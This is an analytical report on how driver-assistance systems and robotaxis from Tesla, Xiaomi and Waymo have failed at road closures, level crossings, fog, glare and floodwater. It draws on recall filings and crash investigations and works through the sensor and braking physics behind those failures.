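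The large verdict is only limited evidence about the engineering, because the jury was deciding who was legally responsible and had to consider warnings and marketing as well as software. It is uncertain whether a better Autopilot would have stopped a car whose driver was pressing the accelerator. A warning would have been much easier to provide. A gentle stop from 62 mph takes about 124 metres, which a car covers in 4.5 seconds if it doesn't slow down. The junction was in a fixed place that any satnav could have looked up, so a car could have sounded an alarm by comparing its speed with the distance to the end of the road, without having to recognise anything around it.

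### Mountain View: the space between two lanes

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X on Autopilot was heading south on US 101 in Mountain View, California, where a left-hand exit splits off the main road. A paved triangle with a concrete barrier at its far end separates the two.

The lines on either side of such a triangle start together and spread apart. If they diverge at 2°, they are 3.7 metres apart, the width of a lane, after about 106 metres. From there, software that looks for two lines with clear road between them can easily mistake the triangle for a lane.

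The Tesla steered left into the triangle. It had been following another car at about 62 mph, and with no car ahead it then accelerated towards its set speed of 75 mph. It hit the end of the barrier at about 71 mph without braking, and the driver died. The NTSB attributed the crash to the limitations of Autopilot, which steered the car out of its lane, and to the driver's failure to respond, probably due to distraction by a phone game. Tesla's collision avoidance functions were not designed to detect the crash cushion in front of the barrier. The NTSB also concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the state had repaired that cushion, which another car had crushed 11 days earlier.

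A detailed map would have marked the triangle as an area with no lane. It could have prevented this error, but only in a car that could measure its position accurately enough to distinguish the triangle from the lane beside it.

### A diversion at 116 km/h

In March 2025, roadworks closed one side of an expressway in Anhui province, China, and diverted traffic to the other side. On the night of the 29th, a Xiaomi SU7 approached at 116 km/h (72 mph) with its Level 2 highway assistance on. According to Xiaomi's published log, the car warned of an obstacle at 22:44:24 and began to slow. A second later the driver took over, braking and steering. The car's last known speed was about 97 km/h. Between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28 it hit a concrete barrier, and the three students on board died.

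The warning therefore came two to four seconds before impact. At 116 km/h, a car travels 64 to 129 metres in that time. A hard stop at 8 m/s² takes 81 metres, including the distance covered in the half-second before the brakes act. If the warning came four seconds before impact, the car could have stopped by itself by immediately braking as hard as possible. A driver who has to look up, work out where the road now goes and then brake may need another second and a half, or 48 metres.

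Xiaomi also said that its automatic emergency braking (AEB) did not respond to cones or water-filled barriers, and that this was normal for the industry. AEB is designed this way because cones often stand close to open lanes, and a car that braked hard for each one would be dangerous in roadworks. But crews also use cones and barriers to close roads, so the car's last layer of protection does not respond to a closure marked with them.

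### Waymo and closed freeways

A driverless car has to recognise a road closure without a driver to correct it. In April 2024, before Waymo carried passengers on freeways, one of its empty cars in San Francisco came to a closed road beside a freeway ramp and pulled over in an area behind cones. Five more Waymos and several human drivers followed it in. The first car couldn't reroute because its only other way out was the freeway, where Waymo still required a human driver, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024).

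Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the incidents that led to Waymo's June 2026 recall, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes those that led to a further recall in November.

| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1, in Phoenix | drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks |
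| 19 April | 5, in Phoenix | the same |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | the same |

The June recall covered all 3,871 Waymo vehicles with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo gave two causes, which could occur together or separately. One was a failure to recognise the construction zone. The other was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", which is a planning error.

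The second cause can occur in a planner that scores its candidate paths. If the penalty for staying near a hazard is larger than the penalty for crossing a row of cones, the planner chooses the closed lane, even when the software has detected every cone. US guidance lets crews place cones up to 130 feet (40 metres) apart along a straight closure on a 65 mph road, so a car that treats each cone as a separate small obstacle will find plenty of room between them. The software has to join the cones into a line and treat that line as the edge of the road.

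One passenger's account of the night of 18 May fits this explanation. Elliot Slade said the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then steered through the cones and sped up, with a police car in pursuit, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life*. The acceleration sounds bizarre, but a closed lane is an empty one. If the planner still held the normal freeway limit for that stretch, an empty lane would have been a reason to go faster. (Waymo hasn't confirmed this, and it is only the simplest explanation.)

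Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April incidents until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. After 18 May it stopped freeway trips again. It installed new software on all the affected cars between 16 and 29 June, and began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. The software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned roadworks in advance and give remote assistants more ways to help. Passengers in Phoenix could take freeway rides again from 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

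The problem returned in October. On 6 November, after eight more incidents, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways so that they would encounter fewer closures. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that crews had coned off, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). When California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market but continued testing with a specialist at the wheel (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

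Waymo filed the new recall on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, so the newer hardware had evidently not fixed the problem. The company attributed the incidents to unusual circumstances and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. At the end of November, the only protection against the closed-lane problem was to keep the cars off freeways. A second recall, filed the same day, concerns police officers directing traffic by hand at junctions, and Waymo had already finished the software for it on 6 November.

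Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the November recall's closed-lane incidents. In May it had said that its cars safely got through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026). The 13 incidents in the June filing fell within 38 days, which at 10,000 encounters a day is one failure in about 29,000. But the failures were all on freeways, and most of the encounters were probably on city streets, where cars meet roadworks at low speed. A more useful rate would divide the failures by the number of closed freeway lanes and ramps that the cars came to. That number must be much smaller, and it could be small enough to make the failure rate alarming.

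The incidents also clustered, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. As with the towed pickup in Phoenix, when one Waymo mishandles a situation, the next one is likely to mishandle it too.

### Gates, chains and railway crossings

Some roads are closed by a single thin object. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles whose software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo told the agency that the fault could lie in how the software detected the object or how it responded.

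A chain across a road is hard to detect because it is so thin. If a lidar's scan lines are 0.1° apart vertically, they are about 5 centimetres apart at 30 metres. A chain 1 centimetre thick can hang between two of them and return only a faint echo, or none. Software that filters out isolated points as dust or rain may discard the few echoes it gets. The map is little help, because the same access road can be open in the afternoon and chained at night.

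Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. It released the final software that November and had updated the whole fleet by 26 December. It then filed the recall in May 2025 to meet its reporting obligations. Waymo says the update made these collisions significantly less likely, but the filing doesn't include collision rates from before or after the update.

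Railway crossings close a road for a few minutes at a time, and a mistake there can kill many people. In September 2025 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to investigate how Tesla's FSD (Supervised) behaves at these crossings. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025), cites an NBC News investigation in which at least six owners described crashes or near-collisions at or near train tracks. In one case in Ohio, according to the letter, the signals had been flashing for several seconds when a car drove through a lowered crossing arm and skidded off the road near an oncoming train.

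The software can recognize a rail crossing by its flashing lights, its striped arm and often the train itself, but it can misread each of these. The lights alternate, so a single camera frame may show one of them dark. The arm is a narrow bar against a cluttered background, and the side of a moving train doesn't look much like any road vehicle. These are plausible causes, but nobody has published data showing which of them mattered in the owners' cases.

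On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into traffic violations by cars using FSD, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. Most of the reports concerned red lights and driving into opposing lanes, but NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) states that the agency will also consider behaviour at railway crossings. FSD is a Level 2 system, so the agency asks whether drivers have enough warning and time to correct the car. They may have very little at a crossing, because a driver who expects the car to stop can't tell that it won't until it fails to slow down, and by then it may be too close to stop before the tracks.

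### Detecting that the map is wrong

A car with a prior map can in principle detect that the road has changed. It first works out its position from things that roadworks seldom move, such as buildings, bridges and lamp posts. The software then uses that position and the map to calculate where the sensors should detect features like lane lines and kerbs, and compares this with what they do detect. Some systems use fixed rules, such as reporting a change when an expected line is missing from many frames in a row. Others train a neural network to determine whether the camera image matches a picture of the map drawn from the same viewpoint.

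When what the car detects doesn't match its map, the system still has to work out why. A missing lane line may mean that a crew has painted a new layout, but the line may also be worn, covered by snow or hidden behind a lorry. A row of cones across the lane is much stronger evidence that the layout has changed. Some changes can't be seen at the place where they matter. The 55 mph limit in the Philadelphia Mach-E's map was wrong for the whole work zone, but the car could detect the error only where there was a sign.

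Real changes are rare, and that limits what one car can conclude. Suppose that one ramp in 1,000 is closed on a given night, that the software notices 80% of closures, and that it raises a false alarm at 1% of open ramps. These figures are invented, but not unreasonable. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the ramp is really closed is:

0.001 × 0.8 / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.07

If a second car independently raises the same alarm, the probability rises to about 87%. A fleet can therefore confirm a change quickly, but the first car to encounter it has to drive without that confirmation. Reports from cars that run the same software also aren't really independent.

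At 7%, abandoning the route would usually be a mistake, but driving on at 65 mph would also be wrong. The sensible response is to slow down and gather more evidence, which adds a few seconds to the trip if the alarm is false. Waymo's June software did this when it slowed the car for roadworks that were only a possibility. This approach fails when a closure raises no alarm, because the software then has no reason to slow the car.

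*Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) provides more than 1,000 recorded drives with detailed maps, and in about 200 of them the road had changed since it was mapped. Because real changes are so scarce, Lambert and Hays trained their models mostly on artificial ones, which they made by editing correct maps. The models were less accurate on the real changes than on the edited maps. Real changes can be less tidy than an edit such as a deleted crosswalk, because work such as repaving may be only half finished.

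*ROADWork* (2024), a dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, covers work zones in 18 US cities. It tests whether software can find cones, barriers and workers, read temporary signs and predict the path that people drove. General-purpose detectors did badly. Training them on the dataset raised their average precision, a 0-to-100 score for finding objects without false alarms, by 32 points. The best path predictions were within half a degree of the human route in 75% of cases. That is less than half a metre off at a distance of 50 metres, which is accurate enough to drive on, but missing that mark in a quarter of cases is far too often for a driverless car.

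Planners in the interPlan simulations did badly at roadworks even though they were given the position of every obstacle, so detecting roadworks is not enough to handle them. No published test covers the whole sequence at freeway speed, from the first sign to the decision to leave the road.

### Are prior maps worth having?

The best argument for prior maps is that they cover road the sensors can't yet detect. The end of the road at Key Largo was permanent, and even a basic road map would have shown it kilometres ahead. At Mountain View, a detailed map could have shown that the space between the lines was not a lane. Maps also give a system something to compare with its camera images. A system that has only cameras can't detect that a lane is missing, because it lacks that comparison.

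Critics object that detailed maps are expensive to make, go out of date without warning, and tie a system to the places its maker has surveyed. A more serious objection is that software can rely too heavily on a map. If the map shows an open lane and only a few scattered cones mark the closure, a planner that gives more weight to the map will drive on. Waymo's cars carry detailed maps and several kinds of sensor, and they still entered closed lanes at least 24 times in 2026.

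That record doesn't show that cars would do better without maps. Waymo blamed recognition and priorities, and a car with no map would also need to get both right. The Xiaomi crash and the FSD reports show how much can go wrong when a car has to work out a closure or a crossing as it arrives. On this evidence, a map is worth having for permanent features, as long as the planner gives a row of cones priority over it.

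For planned closures, the work schedule is a better source than the map or the sensors. The zones that six Waymos entered in Phoenix were planned in advance. Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, says transport agencies are already working to feed roadworks data into exchanges that connect directly to vehicles. Such a feed would have to be accurate to the lane and the hour, since crews start late and move their cones. It would also miss unplanned closures, such as the moving roadblock that California Highway Patrol cars created on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November by slowing all the traffic. A Waymo tried to get past the patrol cars, briefly using the shoulder.

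## Sudden changes in weather, light and road surface

Fog or low sun makes everything in front of the car harder to see, often within seconds. Sometimes the sensors lose range and the software doesn't detect this, so the car holds its speed on a road that its cameras barely show. At other times the sensors detect a hazard, such as floodwater, but the software underestimates the danger.

The best evidence on lost visibility concerns Tesla's FSD, which a driver supervises, and the best evidence on misjudged hazards concerns Waymo's driverless cars.

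### What each condition does to the sensors

Fog droplets scatter light, so objects fade into a uniform grey as they get farther away. If V is the visibility, meaning the distance at which only 5% of an object's contrast remains, the share that remains at distance d is:

e^(−3d/V)

Lidar has no automatic advantage over a camera in fog. When visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast, which may still be enough for a good camera. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so its echo keeps only e^(−6d/V) of its clear-air strength, where d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility. That is 5% at 50 metres and 0.25% at 100 metres. Droplets close to the sensor also send back echoes.

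Radar does much better. Its waves are 3.9 mm long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, and pass through fog almost unaffected. Raindrops are closer in size to the waves, so they scatter more of them. Heavy rain, at 25 mm an hour, roughly halves the strength of the echo from a car 150 metres away. Because radar echoes fade with the fourth power of distance, this shortens the radar's range by only about a sixth. A crust of slush on the antenna can weaken the signal more than the rain between the radar and the car.

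Low sun mainly affects cameras. Dirt on the windscreen and reflections inside the lens spread sunlight across the whole image. Suppose a dark car is half as bright as the road behind it, which gives a contrast of 50%. If the stray light is four times as bright as the road, the contrast falls to:

(1 − 0.5) / (1 + 4) = 0.10

Around the sun itself the pixels reach their maximum value, and no later processing can recover what was there.

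| Condition | Camera | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, fine dust | contrast fades with distance | almost unaffected | range drops sharply, stray echoes near the car |
| Heavy rain | drops distort the image, the wet road hides lane lines | slightly shorter range | shorter range, stray echoes |
| Spray behind a lorry | loses the road for a few seconds | little affected | the cloud can look solid |
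| Low sun | image washes out or saturates | unaffected | more noise when facing the sun |
| Darkness | depends on headlamps and street lighting | unaffected | unaffected |
| Snow | lane lines disappear, snow sticks to the glass | slush can block the antenna | flakes return echoes, drifts hide the kerb |

Darkness affects only the camera, but Ford's explanation of the BlueCruise crashes suggests that this can be enough to prevent braking at high speed. Fog creates a similar problem because it leaves radar as the only sensor that works well. If the software needs the camera to confirm a stationary object, the car can follow moving traffic through fog and still miss a stopped vehicle.

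### How a system can measure its own visibility

If the software detects nothing ahead, the road may be empty, or there may be something on it beyond the sensors' range. The system therefore needs a separate estimate of how far away it could detect a car.

A car can use lane markings to estimate how far its camera can see. On American freeways, the dashes between lanes usually repeat every 40 feet (12 metres). If the camera normally detects a dozen of them and now detects only the nearest four, its useful range has fallen to about 50 metres. A car with a detailed prior map can do the same with signs and bridges, because the map shows where they should appear. Both methods need visible features, which a worn or snow-covered road may not provide.

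A car with several kinds of sensor can also compare their readings. If the radar is tracking a lorry 120 metres ahead and the camera shows no lorry, the camera has probably lost range. A camera-only car can't make this comparison. If there is a car in front, it can note the distance at which that car disappears.

Engineers can also train a network to classify images as foggy, dusty or full of glare. This works best when the image resembles the labelled examples. Thin haze that thickens over a kilometre is harder to classify because each frame looks much like the one before. Unlike fog or dust, glare is something software could predict before the car comes round a bend, because the time and the car's position and heading determine where the sun will be. Clouds and buildings would make some predictions wrong, but this would do little harm if the car responded by slowing slightly.

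The estimate is useful only if it changes the car's speed. To stop within a visible distance D, with a delay t and braking a, a car can go no faster than:

v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − at

With 60 metres of visibility, a car that starts braking after half a second and slows gently at 3.5 m/s² can stop within the visible distance from at most 42 mph. Hard braking at 8 m/s² raises that limit to 61 mph. In a Level 2 car the driver may have to brake, and if the driver takes two seconds to react before braking hard, the limit is again 42 mph. At ordinary motorway speeds, the warning therefore has to come when visibility drops, because by the time a stopped car appears out of the fog it is too late.

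### Tesla's FSD in glare, fog and dust

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into FSD's performance in reduced visibility, after four crashes. In one, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The other three involved Model 3s.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists six more recent incidents to examine.

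NHTSA alleges a defect in FSD's degradation detection system, the software that should detect when camera performance has dropped and warn the driver. The agency does not treat poor camera performance in fog as a defect in itself. In the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar environments. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

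In low visibility, a camera image that still shows the lane lines and the nearest cars, but has lost everything beyond 60 metres, can pass for a normal view of an empty road. This is harder to deal with than a completely black or white image, which software can readily detect. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* overstates the loss of vision when it describes the system as "essentially blind" in such conditions.

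Tesla first deployed degradation detection when it moved to a camera-only system in mid-2021. It began developing an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA says the incident data raise concerns about the updated software as well as the original. In March the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

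According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The name suggests that the network works from the sensor's raw readings, before ordinary image processing compresses the brightest and darkest areas. That could preserve detail in a washed-out image, but it could not recover saturated pixels and would do little about fog, where the light from a distant car never reaches the lens.

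NHTSA followed up on 2 July 2026 with 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for all the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The document isn't public, and its content may be more mundane than its title suggests.

In its request, NHTSA also asks why Tesla softened the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. Such a change can be justified, because drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds in every patch of haze. But a driver who is already paying too little attention can easily miss a silent yellow message. NHTSA wants to see the studies behind the decision, along with the false alarms and missed detections of two pieces of software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision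 Failsafe Ranker.

Drivers using a Level 2 system can't tell how much fog or glare has impaired the car's cameras. Tesla could reasonably argue that these are the hazards a driver is best placed to notice, because they are visible through the windscreen. But a driver wearing sunglasses behind a lowered sun visor may have a fair view of the road while a camera higher on the glass has almost none. If the car keeps its speed and shows no warning, the driver would naturally conclude that the system is working properly. NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to act.

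NHTSA's letter asks whether public statements about what FSD can do are accurate. Its examples include a post by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". These statements imply that a driver has little reason to take over in fog. If they are inaccurate, Tesla has told its customers to expect more than the system can do.

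Nobody outside Tesla can turn nine crashes among millions of cars into a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. In its July letter, the agency asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would provide part of the data needed to calculate a rate. Mileage driven in poor visibility would be even more useful. Outsiders can check very little of this. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the inquiry's public page were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

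Tesla had until 12 August to reply. No public answer, recall or closure of the case appears to have followed.

### Braking tests in artificial rain and fog

In AAA's 2021 rain test, engineers sprayed water over the windscreens of cars approaching a stationary dummy car. The cars hit it in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. Cars with lane-keeping assistance crossed the lane lines in 69% of runs. The water fell on the glass and not on the road ahead, so the tyres had normal grip and the radar had a nearly normal view. The failures therefore probably came from the water's effect on the camera. Real rain would also lengthen the braking distance, so the results may understate the problem.

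ADAC, the German motoring club, ran a broader test in 2026. It drove six cars at 30 km/h towards a stationary and a moving target in simulated rain, fog and low sun. ADAC used a hall operated by the engineering company AVL, where it could reproduce the same weather for each car, according to 4activeSystems' *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*. (4activeSystems supplied the targets.)

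At this test's low speed of 30 km/h, a car needs less than 9 metres to stop, including a half-second delay before hard braking. Even dense fog with a visibility of 30 metres leaves three times that distance. A car that hits the target therefore had a chance to detect it in time, so the cause is more likely to be how its software handles a poor signal.

This also helps to explain why the car with lidar did not win. A lidar echo from 10 metres away is strong even in fog, but the droplets in between also produce echoes, which the software has to filter out without discarding the target. The detection then has to be certain enough to trigger hard braking. A car with an ordinary camera and radar can do better if its engineers have tuned its filtering and braking decisions for bad weather. The test was run at 30 km/h, so it doesn't show which sensors are best on a motorway. At 130 km/h the ranking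 could be different, because range would matter more.

Euro NCAP's 2026 crash avoidance tests add "robustness layers", which are controlled changes to a standard scenario. Palao, Schram and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, explain that the aim is to reward systems that work consistently outside ideal test conditions. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, measure how these changes affect the sensors' ability to detect and track objects. Such measurements usefully complement a crash test because a car that stops in time may still have nearly lost track of the object.

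### Waymo and flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, and it was found downstream four days later, Traffic Technology Today reported. Sixteen days earlier, another empty Waymo got stuck in high water elsewhere in the city.

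The sensors had at least partly worked. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars "may slow but not stop" on faster roads when they detect a lane that may be impassable. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

Waymo left the cause blank in its filing. The planner may have given the water a penalty that fell as the car slowed, so that driving on slowly scored better than stopping. The software may also have required more certainty before stopping on faster roads, where a stationary car is itself a hazard. That would explain the restriction to those roads. Waymo has confirmed neither explanation.

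On the day of the creek incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars off fast roads that might flood. The filing describes this as a smaller operational design domain, though some news reports called it a software update. The interim remedy did not change what a car would do when it reached deep water. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) required Waymo to file an amended report once it had a final remedy. Waymo said it was developing additional software safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, but it does not appear to have filed a final remedy.

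| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April | San Antonio | an empty car got stuck in high water |
| 20 April | San Antonio | an empty car slowed, drove in and ended up in a creek |
| *20 April* | *all cities* | *Waymo introduced the interim limits* |
| early May | Austin | a car stalled because of water on the road |
| 20 May | Atlanta | an empty car drove into a flooded road and got stuck |
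| 18 November | San Francisco | at least five cars came to a standstill on flooded streets |

The Atlanta incident showed that the interim limits could keep cars off a road only if Waymo knew in time that the road might flood. The company told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding began before the National Weather Service had sent a flash flood advisory, and that these alerts are only one of the inputs it uses. One of the newspaper's videographers spent two and a half hours on a 20-minute commute because the Waymo got stuck three times. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to water from a burst main, which no weather forecast can predict.

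At least one other Waymo had trouble in the storm, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported that Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston the next day. It had already paused service in San Antonio.

In San Francisco, the cars mostly obstructed other traffic. On 18 November, one Waymo blocked a flooded junction beside the Panhandle park, and another stood disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. The mayor counted at least five stranded cars. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reported that the car beside the Panhandle occupied the lane with the shallowest water,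 which other drivers needed. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described the cars as unable or unwilling to drive through water. Waymo's cars had also blocked the city's streets during a power outage in December 2025.

It would be easy to conclude that Waymo had simply made its cars more timid, but there is no public evidence of such a change, and some of the cars may have stopped because water had damaged them. The incidents do show how awkward the choice is. A car should stop when the expected harm of driving on exceeds the harm of stopping:

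p × (harm of entering deep water) > harm of blocking the lane

If entering deep water is 100 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should stop whenever p, the probability that the water is too deep, exceeds 1%. That rule may be right for one car on one evening, but in a storm that puts water across hundreds of junctions, a whole fleet following it would stop at puddles that people drive through. This happened on a small scale in Austin in early May, when a Waymo stalled and drivers in the next lane passed it without difficulty. Raising the threshold would block fewer streets but flood more cars. To reduce both problems, the car needs a better estimate of depth.

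For now, the surest protection against sudden changes in weather is to take the cars off the road. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during the November storm and paused it again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of further heavy rain and coastal flooding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This works well when a storm is forecast, but only a company that owns its whole fleet can do it, and it leaves passengers without a taxi when the weather is at its worst.

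### Why water depth is hard to sense

Fairly small differences in depth matter a great deal. Take a car that weighs 2.2 tonnes and is 4.7 metres long and 1.9 metres wide, and treat its body as a sealed box. It displaces its own weight of water when its underside is this far below the surface:

2,200 kg / (1,000 kg/m³ × 4.7 m × 1.9 m) = 0.25 m

A car with 15 cm of ground clearance floats in about 40 cm of water. It loses most of its grip well before that, because the water carries much of the weight that would otherwise press the tyres onto the road. A current can then push it sideways. In 10 cm of water, the same car could cross slowly with little trouble.

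From a distance, shallow and deep floodwater look alike. A camera 2 metres above the road views water 30 metres away at an angle of less than 4° to the surface. At that angle the water reflects about two-thirds of the light falling on it, so the camera mostly records the sky and the buildings beyond. At 10 metres the water reflects only about 30%, but floodwater is usually muddy, so the road is still hidden.

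Lidar also has difficulty with water on the road. Smooth water reflects most of a pulse away from the car, so the sensor registers a gap. Some pulses bounce off the water onto a wall and return by the same route, which makes the wall appear upside down below the road. Radar doesn't reach the bottom of the water either, because its waves penetrate about a millimetre at most.

A robotaxi could work out the depth of a flood if its map records the height of the road surface. The road's height at the water's edge gives the water level, and subtracting the road's height at any point further in gives the depth there. On a road that dips at 3%, still water is 30 cm deep 10 metres beyond its edge. Waymo's cars carry detailed maps, so they could probably do this, though the company hasn't said whether they do. The method assumes that the water is level and the road is intact, but fast-flowing water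 slopes, and a flood can wash away the tarmac.

An easier way to judge the depth of water on the road is to watch other vehicles. If a car ahead drives through and the water reaches only a third of the way up its wheels, the water is probably about 20 cm deep. A lorry getting through is weaker evidence that a car can, because a lorry stands higher and weighs more. Like any method that relies on traffic, this one needs other vehicles on the road, and at night there may be none.

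Water-filled potholes pose the same problem on a smaller scale. NHTSA's crash data include a Tesla Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, that drove into one. A puddle 1 cm deep can have the same outline and reflection as a flooded hole 15 cm deep. Swerving around every puddle would be dangerous, so the practical solution is usually to slow down or to use a record of the hole made when the road was dry.

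### Friction and the length of a stop

Ice can be even harder to recognise than water, and its main effect is on braking. The coefficient of friction, μ, is the largest horizontal force the tyres can exert divided by the weight they carry. The hardest possible braking is therefore μg, where g is 9.81 m/s², and the shortest braking distance is:

d = v² / (2μg)

The braking distance doesn't depend on the car's mass. The last column below shows what happens when a car travelling at 30 mph starts braking 13 metres from an obstacle, which is just enough distance to stop on a dry road.

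| Surface | Typical μ | Braking from 30 mph | Braking from 60 mph | Speed left after 13 m, from 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.7 | 13 m | 52 m | 0 mph |
| Wet asphalt | 0.5 | 18 m | 73 m | 16 mph |
| Packed snow | 0.25 | 37 m | 147 m | 24 mph |
| Ice | 0.1 | 92 m | 367 m | 28 mph |

On ice, emergency braking at the normal moment slows the car by about 2 mph, so the car may hit an obstacle at almost full speed even if the system detects it perfectly. WindPress' *Wet Road AEB Tests* draws the same conclusion from tests of a BYD, a Tesla and a Xiaomi in heavy rain. As a press release, it is weak evidence about those three cars, but the general point follows from the formula.

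Steering relies on the same grip as braking. In a bend of radius r, a car slides if its speed exceeds √(μgr). For a radius of 100 metres, that limit is about 59 mph on dry asphalt and 22 mph on ice. A car using most of its grip to turn has little left for braking.

Water can also remove grip altogether. At high speed the tyre can't push the water aside fast enough, and a wedge of water lifts it off the road. An old rule of thumb is that this starts at a speed in mph of about 10.35 times the square root of the tyre pressure in psi, or 62 mph at 36 psi. Worn tyres on deep water can lose contact at lower speeds.

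### Estimating grip before and during braking

Before braking, a car has only indirect evidence of how slippery the road is. The thermometer shows whether ice is possible, although a bridge can freeze while the road on either side stays above freezing. The camera can distinguish snow from dry asphalt fairly well, but wet asphalt and clear ice are much harder to tell apart because both are dark and shiny. Water and ice absorb some infrared wavelengths differently, so a dedicated infrared sensor can help, but it usually measures a small patch of road close to the car.

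Cars can also warn each other about slippery roads, as Volvo's connected cars do. A robotaxi company could share such alerts across its fleet, but the first car to reach a fresh patch of ice would get no warning.

The tyres provide more direct evidence. When a car brakes, its wheels turn slightly more slowly than its speed over the road would require, and engineers call the difference slip. If ω is the wheel's rate of rotation and r its radius:

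slip = (v − ωr) / v

As braking force increases, tyre slip rises gradually at first, then quickly as the tyre nears its limit of grip. Software can recognise the road surface near that limit. Under light braking, slip rises in much the same way on dry and wet asphalt, and variation between tyres can mask the small difference that remains.

Suppose a car briefly brakes at 1.5 m/s², gently enough for passengers not to mind. This requires a friction coefficient (μ) of about 0.15. If the wheels start to slip, the road is icy. If they don't, the test shows only that μ is at least 0.15. It could be 0.25 or 0.7, which from 30 mph means a braking distance of 37 metres or 13. Braking harder would narrow the range, but it would worry passengers and following drivers, and on an icy bend it could start a skid.

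Friction is easy to measure during an emergency stop. Once the anti-lock system is working, the tyres are near their limit, so the car's deceleration divided by g gives the friction coefficient, μ. A car that slows at 2.5 m/s² is on a surface with a μ of about 0.25. By then, however, the system has already chosen when to brake. The measurement helps with the next stop if the surface hasn't changed.

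The sensible course is to combine these clues and assume the most slippery surface that fits them. On a shiny road near freezing, that would mean driving as if μ were 0.1 until there was evidence of better grip. The car would then have to drive very slowly. To stop within 13 metres of starting to brake, which is possible from 30 mph on dry asphalt, it could do only 18 mph on packed snow and 11 mph on ice.

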